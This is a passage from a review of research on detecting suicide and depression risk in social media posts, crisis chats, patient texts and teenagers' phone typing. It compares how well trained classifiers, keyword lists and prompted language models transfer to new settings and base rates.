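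Aguirre and Dredze suspect that the models also reacted too strongly to African American English because the training data contained so little of it. In the smaller dataset, misclassified users wrote 58% of the African American English from women of colour but only 10% of that from men of colour, which doesn't fit the explanation very well. Software had inferred everyone's gender and race from their accounts, so some people may be in the wrong group.

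The idea is still plausible for suicide risk. A dialect, like youth slang, can include expressions of despair that are absent from a model's training data, or ordinary expressions that the model mistakes for signs of risk. A school whose students speak several varieties of English would need the error rates for speakers of each one. The Chinese studies described earlier don't show how well a model would work in a different language, because they used only Chinese text.

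### Old diagnoses and new posts

These datasets mention pop stars from the period when the posts were written. A depression classifier trained in 2015 might not work as well on later posts, which mention other singers, and the people in its training data might no longer be depressed. Harrigian and Dredze investigated both possibilities by returning to the 2012–2015 Twitter dataset and collecting the same users' posts up to 2021.

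They divided the posts into three periods of three years and trained a word-count classifier on each. They used each classifier to predict depression in held-out users in all three periods. To keep the comparison fair, they balanced the two groups, matched them by age and gender, and used 250 posts per person from each period. They also removed tweets about mental health and the fan accounts, horoscopes and other unusual content they had found. They repeated this with 1,000 random splits of the users, and the average AUCs were as follows.

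| Training period | Tested on 2012–2015 | Tested on 2015–2018 | Tested on 2018–2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2015 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| 2015–2018 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| 2018–2021 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

The classifier trained on posts from 2012–2015 did about as well on later posts as classifiers trained on posts from those later years, which is a mildly favourable result for transfer over time. The best score any classifier achieved was lower in the later periods (0.67 and 0.69) than in the original one (0.71).

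One explanation is that some people had recovered, so a label from 2014 was wrong by 2019. Another is that they were still depressed but wrote about it less distinctively. Harrigian and Dredze say the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, newer posts may not make better training data if their labels date from years earlier.

The test was also fairly easy. It followed one cohort of users as they grew older, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would work on the slang of people who joined Twitter in 2020. The researchers could trace 444 of the 477 users in the depression group but only 172 of the 872 controls, and those they couldn't trace had mostly posted less.

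Suicidal thoughts can come and go much faster than a diagnosis of depression. A user-level label based on a post from March may be out of date by April. If a dataset applies that label to a year of the person's posts, it will mark many calm weeks as high risk. To check for this, researchers have to ask people about their suicidal thoughts more than once.

### A Twitter model tested against questionnaires

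*Machine Learning–Based Suicide Risk Prediction Model for Suicidal Trajectory on Social Media* (Kaminsky, McQuaid and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the more favourable tests of a model trained on explicit disclosures. The model, SAIPH, scores tweets for themes such as loneliness, hopelessness and feeling like a burden, then combines these into one risk score. Its developers had trained it on Twitter users who mentioned their own suicidal thoughts and on controls who didn't. In their original tests, it distinguished new users who would later mention such thoughts from those who wouldn't, with an AUC of 0.87. Among people with suicidal thoughts, it identified those with a history of attempts or plans with an AUC of 0.70.

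Those tests still relied on what people said on Twitter. For the new test, the team recruited 159 students at a Canadian university, with an average age of 19, and 307 people from a national survey, with an average age of 49. All had agreed to share their tweets and answered a standard question about suicidal thoughts in the past week. On the students' version, "I feel my family would be better off if I were dead" scores 2 on a scale from 0 to 3. The student who wrote the message about an easier year would also score 2, if that is what she meant.

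In both groups, SAIPH scores from the 12 days before the survey were related to people's answers, more closely in people who tweeted more. It is encouraging that the same pattern appeared among teenagers and middle-aged adults. In the group surveyed repeatedly, a rise in a person's SAIPH score tended to go with a rise in their suicidal thoughts when two surveys were no more than two weeks apart, although the correlation was weak at 0.27.

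Kaminsky and colleagues tested many time windows, from one day upwards, without correcting for the number of tests, so some of their significant results may be due to chance. In the national group, windows of 2 to 11 days showed no clear relationship. But every window longer than 42 days gave a significant result in both groups, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the findings.

The practical value is harder to judge. Too few people reported severe suicidal thoughts for the team to repeat its original yes-or-no predictions with confidence, and it warns readers not to rely on AUCs from such small samples. SAIPH scores were also related to perceived stress but not to depression or anxiety, so the model may partly be detecting stress. Everyone in the study used Twitter, as did the people in the training data, so the study tested the model on new people and against an independent measure,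 but not on a new platform.

Kaminsky and colleagues suggest using SAIPH to alert friends whom users have chosen in advance, rather than to send people to a clinic, because even a good model would raise many false alarms when few people are at risk. The system could prompt these friends to get in touch and perhaps suggest a walk, which would do little harm if the alarm was false.

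## Transfer from public posts to private messages and clinical services

The people in the SAIPH study all used Twitter, as did the people whose tweets trained the model. Messages to a school inbox or a clinic's text line differ from Twitter and Reddit posts in vocabulary and in how much background they include. Someone posting on r/SuicideWatch is writing for strangers, so they have to explain their situation. A student's counsellor may already know about their parents' divorce or last year's hospital stay, so the student can send a short message that mentions neither.

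In a conversation, a message may make sense only with the one before it. If a counsellor asks, "Are you having thoughts of suicide?" and the student replies, "Sometimes, yeah," the student has explicitly disclosed suicidal thoughts, but neither word would signal risk to a classifier that processes only the student's messages.

The classifier's task is also easier when a counsellor has asked about suicide. A student who has hinted at being a burden may say plainly, when asked, whether she has thought about dying. That answer is often in a finished crisis chat, but not in a first message to the school. Crisis counsellors don't always ask, though. *A machine learning approach to identifying suicide risk* (Broadbent, Medina Grespan and colleagues, 2023) cites a study that found no assessment of suicide risk in over half of crisis calls. Some software is also designed to ask. The chatbot in *Human-in-the-Loop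 Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (2026) has instructions to ask a direct safety question when several indirect warning signs occur together.

The base rate changes the most. It was 63% in the 2026 r/SuicideWatch data, but in *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents*, Bloom, Treves and colleagues (2026) found suicide-related language in only 0.44% of what a group of teenagers typed on their phones, even counting jokes. At that base rate, the hypothetical classifier described earlier would have a precision of about 3%.

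### Patients' text messages

Burkhardt, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *From benchmark to bedside*, investigated whether social media posts can help a model recognise suicide risk in text messages from patients to their care providers. The model was intended for Caring Contacts, according to Burkhardt's dissertation, *Needs-driven, utility-oriented, standards-based operationalization of artificial intelligence for clinical decision support* (2022). In this type of programme, staff send brief messages of concern to people at risk of suicide, usually for a year or more. The messages don't ask for a reply (Translational Science Benefits, *Caring Contacts to Prevent Youth Suicide after an Emergency Department Visit*), but someone has to read any replies that patients send.

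The researchers trained a BERT model in stages on suicide-related social media posts, some with risk labels and some without, and on clinical messages. They also customised the schedule for the learning rate, which controls how much each batch of examples changes the model. Too high a rate in a late stage can erase most of what the model learned earlier. The best version had an F1 of 0.797 on the clinical task, compared with 0.734 for the baseline.

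This is good evidence that public posts can be useful for clinical work, despite the differences between the two kinds of text. But the model was also trained on clinical data, so the result doesn't show how well a classifier trained only on posts would do, which is the kind the school would be buying. If precision and recall were equal, an F1 of 0.797 would mean that the model misses about one in five at-risk messages and that about one in five of its flags is false. The overall score also doesn't show whether the posts helped with indirect messages or only with explicit ones.

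Burkhardt and colleagues point out that common performance metrics don't translate directly into practical value. They therefore developed a measure of how much sooner staff would reach patients in distress if they read messages in the order the model ranked them. They estimated a gain of 15 minutes per urgent message.

Sorting messages can save time. In a hypothetical queue, twenty messages are waiting, one of them urgent, and each takes three minutes to handle. In random order, the urgent message waits 28.5 minutes on average. Now suppose a model moves four messages to the front.

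| | Average wait for the urgent message |
|---|---|
| No model | 28.5 minutes |
| Model moves it to the front | 4.5 minutes |
| Model misses it | 34.5 minutes |
| Model with a recall of 0.80 | 0.80 × 4.5 + 0.20 × 34.5 = 10.5 minutes |

The model saves 18 minutes on average, even though three of its four flags are false. But a patient whose message it misses waits six minutes longer than before, because less urgent messages have moved ahead. If the model mostly misses hints, patients who hint at their risk wait longer while those who state it explicitly get faster replies. Six minutes may not matter much, but the delay would be far longer if staff went home after answering the flagged messages.

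### What teenagers type on their phones

Patients who text a clinic know that staff may read their messages. Bloom and colleagues studied more private writing, using an app that recorded what young people typed anywhere on their phones, with their agreement and their parents' permission. Two groups of 208 and 257 teenagers aged 13 to 18 produced more than six million entries, such as messages and web searches. In the first group, about 65% reported current active suicidal thoughts when they joined. A third group had 30 members aged 8 to 16, fewer of whom had current suicidal thoughts.

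Staff labelled all 171,468 entries from 22 of the older teenagers and found 749 that were suicide-related. The researchers chose eleven of the 22 from the second group because these teenagers reported its most severe suicidal thoughts, but only 0.18% of the eleven teenagers' entries were suicide-related.

These labels covered any suicide-related language, including jokes and hyperbole. The first test was therefore whether a tool could recognise that a text mentions suicide, which is much easier than judging risk. Bloom and colleagues compared four main tools:

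- Their own word list for young people had a recall of 0.86 and a precision of 0.57. It included slang such as "kms" ("kill myself").
- GPT-4o mini, which they prompted with eight labelled examples, also had a recall of 0.86, but a precision of only 0.36.
- Two existing word lists, one developed for a crisis text line and the other for a telehealth service, did worse than both.

The study tested off-the-shelf tools but doesn't report testing a classifier trained on labelled forum posts. Bloom and colleagues note that suicidal language is more frequent and often more explicit on r/SuicideWatch than on phones, which is a good reason to expect a forum-trained classifier to do badly on private messages.

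The comparison also favoured the new word list, because the researchers had refined it on 12,000 other entries from the first group, while GPT-4o mini had only the instructions and eight examples. GPT-4o mini is also a small model from 2024, so its low precision is weak evidence of how the best current models would perform. Each tool found about 640 of the 749 suicide-related entries, but the word list raised roughly 490 false alarms and GPT-4o mini about 1,150.

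In the youngest group, only 34 of 54,221 entries were suicide-related, and the new list's F1 fell from 0.68 to 0.40. Bloom and colleagues attribute the drop to the low base rate, which alone would have reduced F1 to about 0.27 if recall and the false-alarm rate had stayed the same. So there is no sign that the list became worse at telling suicide-related entries from others, although 34 entries are too few to be sure.

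#### Jokes and serious statements

Staff then read all 8,247 entries that the new list had flagged in the first group and judged 4,399 (53%) to be suicide-related. The researchers estimate that about 20% of the suicide-related entries were jokes or hyperbole. Only 14.5% were serious statements about the writer's own current, active suicidal thoughts or behaviour, including requests for help. Others concerned friends, films or celebrities.

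A word list can't distinguish "missed the bus kms" ("kill myself") from "thinking about kms". GPT-4o mini also performed poorly when the researchers asked it which flagged entries were serious, current and about the writer, even with up to 100 surrounding entries as context. It found 65% of the entries that staff had put in this category, and only 34% of the entries it picked were correct. The app didn't record messages that the teenagers received, so the model had no access to friends' replies, such as "lol" or "are you ok?", which might have clarified some cases.

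The distinction between jokes and serious statements matters. Jokes were about equally common among teenagers with and without a history of suicidal thoughts or behaviour (odds ratio 0.98), but serious first-person statements about current, active suicidal thoughts or behaviour were more common among those with such a history (odds ratio 3.27).

Even a weak filter can help when researchers add up many entries per person. The odds ratio for language flagged by the word list alone was 1.33 in the first group and 1.35 in the second. Filtering the flagged entries with GPT-4o mini raised the odds ratios to 2.70 and 2.38, making the difference between the groups clearer even though the model often misjudged individual entries. The school would have to act on individual messages, where those errors don't average out. The study compared teenagers by their past and current suicidality, so it doesn't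 show which language precedes an attempt.

#### Hints without recognisable wording

The recall of 0.86 applies to entries that staff recognised as suicide-related. Staff used the surrounding messages to resolve ambiguities but never labelled an entry as suicide-related from context alone. The more detailed coding covered only entries that the word list had flagged, so it excluded hints expressed in other words. Bloom and colleagues mention references to past attempts that only someone who knew the writer's history would understand. The study therefore shows how hard it is to interpret suicidal language that a tool has found, but gives little information about how often teenagers hint at suicidal thoughts in ordinary words.

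Some of this writing had no audience. About 12% of flagged entries in each of the two older groups came from apps such as web browsers, notes and YouTube. A teenager who searches for a hotline may have told nobody, and the search won't appear in the school's inbox.

### Models trained by crisis services

Crisis services have their own labelled conversations, so researchers can train and test a model on the same kind of text. Studies that do this show what a model can learn when its training data come from the right setting and what it still misses, but they don't test transfer from public posts.

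Broadbent and colleagues used 5,992 conversations from SafeUT, a text-based crisis service for people in Utah, Idaho and Nevada. A typical conversation had 20 messages from the client and 17 from counsellors. Counsellors rated 14.7% of the conversations as more than low risk. The researchers further trained RoBERTa on almost 2.5 million SafeUT messages, then used it in a model trained to predict the counsellors' ratings. They compared this model with logistic regression on TF-IDF word weights.

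| | Neural model | Word weights |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Recall | 62% | 40% |
| Precision | 60% | 76% |

Much of the large difference in recall probably comes from the choice of threshold, since the two models have similar AUCs. The word-weight model flagged fewer conversations, and with a lower threshold its recall would probably have been much closer to the neural model's. Even after training on millions of messages from the same service, the neural model missed 38% of the conversations that counsellors had rated as higher risk.

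Four reviewers read the 32 conversations that one version of the model had missed. Suicidality came up in 24 of them, so clients avoiding the subject can't explain most of the misses. In 20 of the 32, the client's original problem was resolved by the end, and the reviewers rated 15 as lower risk. The model may have given a good ending more weight than the counsellors did.

The other eight conversations contained no discussion of suicidality, yet a counsellor had rated the client as higher risk. Some counsellors may have noticed a hint, and others may have known about the client's earlier conversations, which counsellors could look up but the model could not.

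The reviewers also read 33 false alarms and found that 20 included suicidality. The paper gives conflicting figures for how many they would have flagged themselves. In its table, they rated 13 of the 33 as higher risk, but in its text, they rated only about 40% as lower risk, which would leave about 20 as higher risk. Broadbent and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned real signs of risk despite inconsistent ratings by busy counsellors. This is possible, but the team reviewed only the model's errors and not conversations on which the model and the counsellor agreed, so they could not tell whether the counsellors' ratings were less reliable when the two disagreed.

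#### Indirect signs in hotline chats

In the Israeli hotline study described earlier, Levi-Belz and colleagues also tracked which themes were linked to imminent risk as each chat went on. Language about a plan and intent was already a strong sign a quarter of the way through (odds ratio 1.56). After about 40% of the chat, language about self-harm was also a sign, but a much weaker one (odds ratio 1.13). Feeling trapped, which people can express without mentioning suicide, was weakly associated with imminent risk 70% of the way through (odds ratio 1.10) and had no association by the end.

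These results suggest that a model should analyze more than the first few messages. They give less reason to expect it to detect implicit cues, since the model relied mainly on explicit ones and still found only 49% of the imminent-risk chats. Suicidal ideation without a plan was also linked to imminent risk (odds ratio 1.30), although such statements don't routinely trigger the hotline's rescue procedures. The escalation rules therefore probably don't explain everything the model learned.

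*Predicting suicide risk in real-time crisis hotline chats* (Grimland, 2024) describes SR-BERT, a model trained on 17,654 hotline chats, each labelled as suicidal or not. SR-BERT uses a list of phrases for risk factors from the main theories of suicide, which is a sensible way to direct a model towards indirect themes. Broadbent and colleagues object to relying on expert theory in this way, because the theories are necessarily incomplete and a model may generalise better if it learns directly from data. But learning from data only helps a model recognise hints if the data contain enough of them and counsellors labelled them correctly.

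A neural network trained and tested on chats from krisenchat, a German crisis chat service for young people, had an AUC of 0.85 for suicidal ideation and 0.87 for more advanced suicidal engagement. An analysis of its predictions showed that it used self-reference, negation, expressions of low self-esteem and absolutist words such as "always" and "never". None of these mentions suicide, so the model learned more than a few keywords. But like the medical words on Facebook, they are correlates of suicidality, and a chat with no other signs might still score low.

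#### Messages that never reach the model

The design of some systems limits how much implicit language they can detect. Swaminathan, López and colleagues built and deployed a crisis detector for a large US telehealth provider, which they describe in *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* (2023). It filters messages by keyword and then scores the matches with logistic regression, so a message without any of the keywords is never scored, however clear the hint. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reports that the system had a sensitivity (recall) and specificity of 97% and that the response time fell from over 10 hours to 10 minutes. These excellent results come from actual use, whereas the 15 minutes in Burkhardt and colleagues' study was an estimate.

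The telehealth word list that did poorly on teenagers' phones came from this system. Bloom and colleagues used only the terms directly related to suicide, without the logistic regression, so they didn't test the full detector. Their result still shows that a keyword filter can work very well for one service but need rewriting for another group of people.

In *Just in time crisis response*, Bantilan, Malgaroli and colleagues built a training set from the therapy transcripts of 1,864 patients. They found suicidal content by looking for where therapists had responded with suicide prevention. Expert raters then judged how much risk the patient had expressed. This method can find indirect messages that no keyword list would catch, as long as the therapist noticed them. The data is unlikely to include hints that therapists overlooked, for which an alert would be most useful.

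### How nearby messages change a line

The Chinese group chats in SuiChat-CN are public, but their messages are short and depend on one another, like those in a private conversation. Wang and colleagues give two examples. In one, a user writes alarmingly about dying and suicide, but a friend's next message makes clear that the user has just lost a game, and experts rated the risk as low. In the other, a user writes about wanting to "leave", which sounds harmless on its own, but another message in the chat describes life as meaningless, and experts rated the risk as high.

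To measure the effect of context, Wang and colleagues kept only the message in each chat that contained a suicide-related term. This lowered the macro F1 of 21 prompted language models by an average of 3.1 points compared with their scores when given a few examples and the full chat. The score fell for 18 models and rose for three. Masking the suicide-related terms but keeping the rest of the chat lowered macro F1 by 2.4 points, so context mattered only slightly more than keywords for these models.

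The difference was larger for seven models that the researchers fine-tuned on the dataset.

| Model after fine-tuning | Macro F1, full chat segment | Suicide-related terms masked | Only the user's own message |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM4-Z1-9B | 86.9 | 82.0 | 80.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 84.2 | 81.6 | 74.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 83.2 | 85.1 | 74.4 |
| Phi-4 | 81.7 | 79.1 | 78.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen3-8B | 80.5 | 73.9 | 73.4 |
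| Llama3-8B | 79.2 | 80.1 | 73.5 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 64.1 | 64.5 | 61.2 |

All seven models scored lower when given a single message, by 6.1 points on average, while masking the terms lowered their scores by 1.9 points. Models evidently need training to use a conversation well. The single-message scores are still fairly high, probably because each message contained a term from the researchers' list. A message like the student's might not contain one, and the surrounding conversation would then matter more.

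The dataset may also understate how much context matters. In one stage of labelling, 17 language models voted on 11,189 conversations, and Wang and colleagues excluded the 36% on which fewer than two-thirds of the weighted votes agreed. Conversations that are hard to interpret without careful reading were probably more likely to be excluded.

In another test, the models received only the first 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of each chat. They could identify harmless chats early, but they recognised most suicide attempts only after seeing most of the conversation. Wang and colleagues conclude that evidence of high risk often appears late. However, the pattern could also come from how they built the dataset. They selected messages containing a suicide-related term and added the messages before and after each one, so the first 30% of a segment would often leave out the selected message. A fairer test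 would start each conversation at its actual first message and count how many messages the model needed before it raised an alert.

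## Methods meant to improve transfer

The fine-tuned models in the SuiChat-CN tests were trained on thousands of labelled chats similar to the test chats. A school is unlikely to have that many labelled messages, so it would need a classifier that can learn from public posts without learning patterns specific to one forum, or one that needs no labelled posts. Song and colleagues' two-stage system adds a language model to a classifier trained in the usual way. Other teams have changed the training, and some of the best tests again concern depression.

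### Limiting a model to symptoms

A model can't use a shortcut that is absent from its input. *Improving the Generalizability of Depression Detection by Leveraging Clinical Questionnaires*, by Thong Nguyen and colleagues, applies this idea to depression. The team started from the PHQ-9, a nine-question form clinicians use to screen for depression. Its questions cover low mood, loss of interest, sleep, appetite, tiredness, concentration, self-esteem, slowed or restless movement, and thoughts of self-harm.

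For each symptom, the researchers wrote phrase patterns such as "can't sleep" and collected Reddit posts that matched them. They discarded matches that were hypothetical, negated, cheerful or about someone else. Their counterexamples included posts that mentioned sleep without matching a pattern, and copies of matching posts with "I" changed to "she". They then trained a small classifier for each symptom on BERT's representation of the text.

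A second model classifies the person as depressed or not, using only nine symptom scores for each post. If the comparison group writes more about boy bands, this model cannot directly use that difference. The student's message about an easier year might get a high score for self-esteem or self-harm, but the word "home" would not count for or against her.

The team compared this design with an unrestricted BERT model on three Reddit datasets. RSDD, which Yates and colleagues built from self-reported diagnoses, leaves out posts about mental health. eRisk keeps those posts and has 214 people with self-reported diagnoses and 1,493 controls. TRT compares 6,805 members of r/depression with 57,155 users of r/AskReddit. The last row of the table averages the six transfers.

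| Trained on → tested on | AUC, BERT | AUC, symptom scores | F1, BERT | F1, symptom scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRT → eRisk | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| TRT → RSDD | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| RSDD → eRisk | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| RSDD → TRT | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| eRisk → RSDD | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| eRisk → TRT | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Average | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.43 |

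The restriction helped most when the training data came from TRT, where a model can do well by telling r/depression from r/AskReddit. It didn't help when the data came from RSDD, whose builders had already removed the most obvious shortcuts. A variant that passed on more detail about each symptom had a higher F1 than BERT on all six pairs, but it gained only 0.02 and 0.05 when it was trained on RSDD. Restricting the model therefore seems mainly to compensate for badly matched training data.

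BERT's F1 of 0.15 on eRisk, the most striking figure in the table, is partly due to a cutoff that didn't suit the new dataset. BERT's AUC on the same users was 0.84, so it ranked them almost as well as the symptom model did. Flagging every user would have given a higher F1, about 0.22. A small labelled sample from eRisk might have been enough to correct the cutoff. The rise in AUC from 0.66 to 0.78 on RSDD is better evidence that symptoms can improve transfer, because changing the cutoff doesn't affect AUC.

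*Psychiatric Scale Guided Risky Post Screening for Early Detection of Depression* (2022) avoids the threshold problem by reporting only AUC for transfer between datasets. Its method uses descriptions from a psychiatric scale to select 16 of a person's posts, which a BERT-based model then uses to classify the person. Across six pairs of datasets, the version with the best average result combined the scale's descriptions with direct indicators of depression. Explicit signals can evidently help on new data, as long as the model doesn't depend on them alone.

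Limiting a model to symptoms lowered its performance on held-out users from the dataset it was trained on. BERT's F1 was 0.82 on TRT, 0.53 on RSDD and 0.71 on eRisk, compared with 0.64, 0.47 and 0.54 for the symptom scores. A buyer who saw only those results would choose BERT. Loosening the limit even slightly can let the model use shortcuts again. When Nguyen and colleagues added a tenth score that could capture any feature useful for prediction, the AUC for training on TRT and testing on RSDD fell to 0.59, below BERT's.

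The quality of the phrase patterns would matter a great deal for suicide risk. The self-harm symptom contributed more to detecting depression than any other, and removing it lowered F1 by 0.17. To check whether the symptom classifiers could recognise phrases they hadn't learned from, the researchers divided each symptom's patterns into two groups, trained on one and tested on the other. For self-harm, the F1 scores were 0.68 and 0.66, so the classifier did learn to recognise more than the phrases it was trained on. But all of these phrases were clear enough for someone to list, and a subtler phrase such as "an easier year without me" might not be.

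### Training on posts from before a diagnosis

Liu and colleagues left the model unrestricted and trained it on posts written before users were diagnosed. After a diagnosis, people may write about medication, therapists and the diagnosis itself, and a classifier can rely on these clues instead of learning subtler ones. Earlier posts contain fewer of these clues and are closer to what a screening tool would receive, since it is meant to find people who haven't been diagnosed yet.

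Liu and colleagues tested their classifiers on people whose depression labels came from a survey, and found that training on pre-diagnosis posts improved performance for many types of classifier. This is a harder test than transfer between the Reddit datasets. The labels in all three of those datasets depend on what people said or where they posted, so a model can perform better by recognising people who talk openly about depression. This helps much less when the labels come from a survey.

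It is less clear how far back the training posts should go. Someone diagnosed in June may have been depressed in May but well the previous summer. Older posts contain less talk of treatment, but more of them are mislabeled. Harrigian and Dredze think probably only a small fraction of a person's posts is suitable for training. The fraction may be even smaller for suicidal thoughts, which change faster than depression.

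### Predicting a first post on r/SuicideWatch

The equivalent for suicide risk is to train on what people wrote before they disclosed suicidal thoughts. Soorya Ram Shimgekar and colleagues tried this with 1,000 Reddit users in *Detecting Early and Implicit Suicidal Ideation via Longitudinal and Information Environment Signals* (October 2025). The 500 cases had posted on r/SuicideWatch at least once, and the researchers labeled everything each user had written before their first post there as positive. The 500 controls had never taken part in a mental-health community, and the researchers used the first ten posts by each.

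The team also tested whether other people's writing would help. They linked users who had commented on each other's posts, followed these links for up to three steps from each user, and ranked the people they found by how central they were in the network. The ten highest-ranked became that user's "top neighbours". They then fine-tuned DeBERTa, a newer encoder related to BERT, on different combinations of text.

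| Text the model received | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own posts | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Own posts and comments | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Own posts and comments, and replies from others | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Only the top neighbours' posts | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Own posts and the top neighbours' posts | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| All of these | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.64 |

Adding neighbours' posts to the user's own raised F1 by 6 points, from 0.84 to 0.90, while adding replies to the user lowered it. The researchers report an average improvement of 10%, but this is over several baselines, including weak ones.

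Shimgekar and colleagues suggest that replies dilute the signal because they often contain sympathy and advice. DeBERTa's input limit of 512 tokens, or a few hundred words, may be another reason. If the program joined all the text before cutting it to length, comments and replies would have pushed out some of the user's own posts. This limit could also explain why the model did worst when given all the text.

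#### Later posting as an outcome

One advantage of using a later r/SuicideWatch post as the outcome is that nobody assigns the label by reading the text the model will classify, so a post can count as positive even if no annotator would have noticed anything in it. Two psychologists on the team reviewed the histories of 150 cases. They found no explicit suicidal content before the first r/SuicideWatch post in 87% of cases and only vague or indirect distress in the other 13%, so the model was working mostly without explicit signals.

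The label is less reliable as a sign of suicidal thoughts. In the same review, 84% of first posts on r/SuicideWatch disclosed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or an acute crisis, so about one case in six may not belong in the group. The data also seem to cover only April 2019, so someone whose "first" post appeared that month could have already posted there in March. The posts treated as early would then have been written after a disclosure.

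A bigger problem is that the study uses public disclosure as its outcome. Shimgekar and colleagues want to find people who don't disclose suicidal thoughts, but everyone in the case group disclosed them publicly, on average 1.5 days after their last post elsewhere. Someone who tells only her sister can never be a case. The study is better described as a forecast of who is about to post on a suicide forum, which could still be useful to a platform that wants to offer help a day or two sooner.

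The choice of controls makes even that forecast look easier than it is. Cases could have posted on r/depression before r/SuicideWatch, but the controls excluded anyone who had posted on either. The two groups' neighbours probably differ in the same way. Mental health and life struggles made up 23.7% of the topics in posts by cases' neighbours, compared with 11.8% for controls' neighbours. The model may have learned to recognise people who take part in mental-health communities. A fairer comparison group would be members of r/depression who never post on r/SuicideWatch.

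Half the users in the study were cases. At a base rate of 1%, with the same recall and false-alarm rate, precision would fall from 0.90 to about 0.08. The researchers trained and tested on the same platform, so the result doesn't show that neighbours' posts improve transfer. A school inbox doesn't include posts from a student's network, so the school would have to collect messages from the student's friends to use this method.

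### Borrowing labels from related forums

A team can also add more people to the training data, rather than more of each person's writing. *Weak supervision* means training on labels that come from a rule or another low-effort source, without an expert checking each one. *Weakly-Supervised Methods for Suicide Risk Assessment* (Yang, Zhang and Muresan, 2021) used it because the 2019 competition data contained too few users at low and medium risk. The team labelled every user in a sample from r/depression as medium risk and every user in a sample from r/Anxiety as low risk. The added data was 8% of the size of the original training data.

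| Added users | Label | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.427 |
| r/depression | Medium risk | 0.498 |
| r/Anxiety | Low risk | 0.478 |
| Both | Medium and low risk | 0.463 |
| Unrelated communities, such as sports | Low risk | 0.460 |
| Unrelated communities | Crowd workers' ratings | 0.408 |

Adding r/depression data produced a gain of 0.071. Adding data from unrelated communities, labelled low-risk, produced a gain of 0.033, nearly half as much, so the connection to mental health explains only part of the r/depression gain. On the validation set, macro F1 peaked at 0.471 when the added r/depression data equalled 8% of the training data, and fell to 0.408 at 32%.

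The results for each risk level don't fit the explanation that the new users helped just by supplying missing examples of the level they were assigned. Adding r/depression users as medium risk raised the F1 for low risk from 0.077 to 0.273 but barely changed the F1 for medium risk, which went from 0.333 to 0.327. Adding r/Anxiety users as low risk helped medium risk about as much as low risk. The test set had only 125 users, so a few people at the middle levels could account for much of this pattern.

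The evaluation also does not measure transfer to a new domain, because the test users came from r/SuicideWatch even though the extra training data came from other forums. Yang and colleagues applied their best model to 2,863 posts from r/opiates, a forum about opioid use, and it assigned at least some risk to 69% of them. They take the rough similarity between this figure and an earlier team's crowd ratings as support. But the 2,863 posts had no labels, so the 69% could include many false alarms.

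The borrowed labels could do harm at the school. A model that learns to rate every r/depression user as medium risk may give the same rating to a student who is depressed but not suicidal. Yang and colleagues found a related error in their own results. The model predicted high risk for a user who had written about sadness and having no interest in living, but who didn't expect to act. The reference label was low risk.

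### Replacing training examples with written definitions

A prompted language model classifies text using written definitions instead of labelled posts, so it isn't trained on a particular forum in the usual sense. In September 2026, Krishnan and colleagues compared this approach with trained classifiers and with a *moderation API*, a vendor's service that scores text for policy categories, including self-harm. They were motivated partly by California's SB 243, which requires operators of companion chatbots to measure suicidal ideation with evidence-based methods.

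The researchers collected 516 posts from r/SuicideWatch by hand over one week in May 2026. Jungjin Kim, a psychiatrist and co-author, rated 127 of them as Indicator, 54 as Ideation, 123 as Behavior and 212 as Attempt. These proportions don't reflect the forum as a whole, because the team looked for posts at risk levels that were scarce in its collection.

Two other psychiatrists rated a random 20 of the posts. The researchers measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and counts a two-level disagreement four times as heavily as a one-level disagreement. Kappa was between 0.938 and 0.957 for each pair of psychiatrists, and no two ratings were more than one level apart. This is encouraging, but 20 posts are too few to show how well psychiatrists would agree on the Ideation level, and only one person judged the other 496 posts.

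OpenAI's API returns numerical scores rather than clinical levels, so the team chose cutoffs after looking at how the scores were distributed across the four levels. One version used the higher of two self-harm scores, and the other used a weighted combination of three. The trained classifiers learned from four-fifths of the posts at a time and rated the remaining fifth. The language models received Kim's short definitions and four examples of how to apply them, such as treating "I want to die" without a plan as Ideation.

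"High-risk F1" in the table treats Behavior and Attempt as positive and the two lower levels as negative. Kappa measures agreement between each method's ratings and Kim's.

| Method | Macro F1 | Kappa | High-risk F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderation API, fixed cutoffs | 0.377 | 0.567 | 0.850 |
| Moderation API, weighted scores | 0.395 | 0.604 | 0.860 |
| TF-IDF and logistic regression | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0.858 |
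| MentalBERT and logistic regression | 0.487 | 0.607 | 0.818 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.489 | 0.571 | 0.748 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.498 | 0.684 | 0.855 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.505 | 0.631 | 0.789 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.520 | 0.656 | 0.773 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.562 | 0.696 | 0.836 |

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, was the best at sorting posts into the four levels. The API was as good as any method at separating the two higher levels from the two lower ones, but it often chose the top level, Attempt, when a lower one was correct. With weighted scores, it rated 69 of the 123 Behavior posts and 21 of the 54 Ideation posts as Attempt. A platform that responded differently to each level would send an emergency response to many people who needed a conversation.

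The advantage over trained classifiers is smaller and less consistent. Krishnan and colleagues write that every prompted model had a higher macro F1 than all four trained ones, but Gemma 3n, a small model not shown in the table, scored 0.456, below MentalBERT. The trained models also had little chance to do well, because they had only about 413 posts to learn from and the researchers trained a logistic regression on MentalBERT's output without fine-tuning the encoder.

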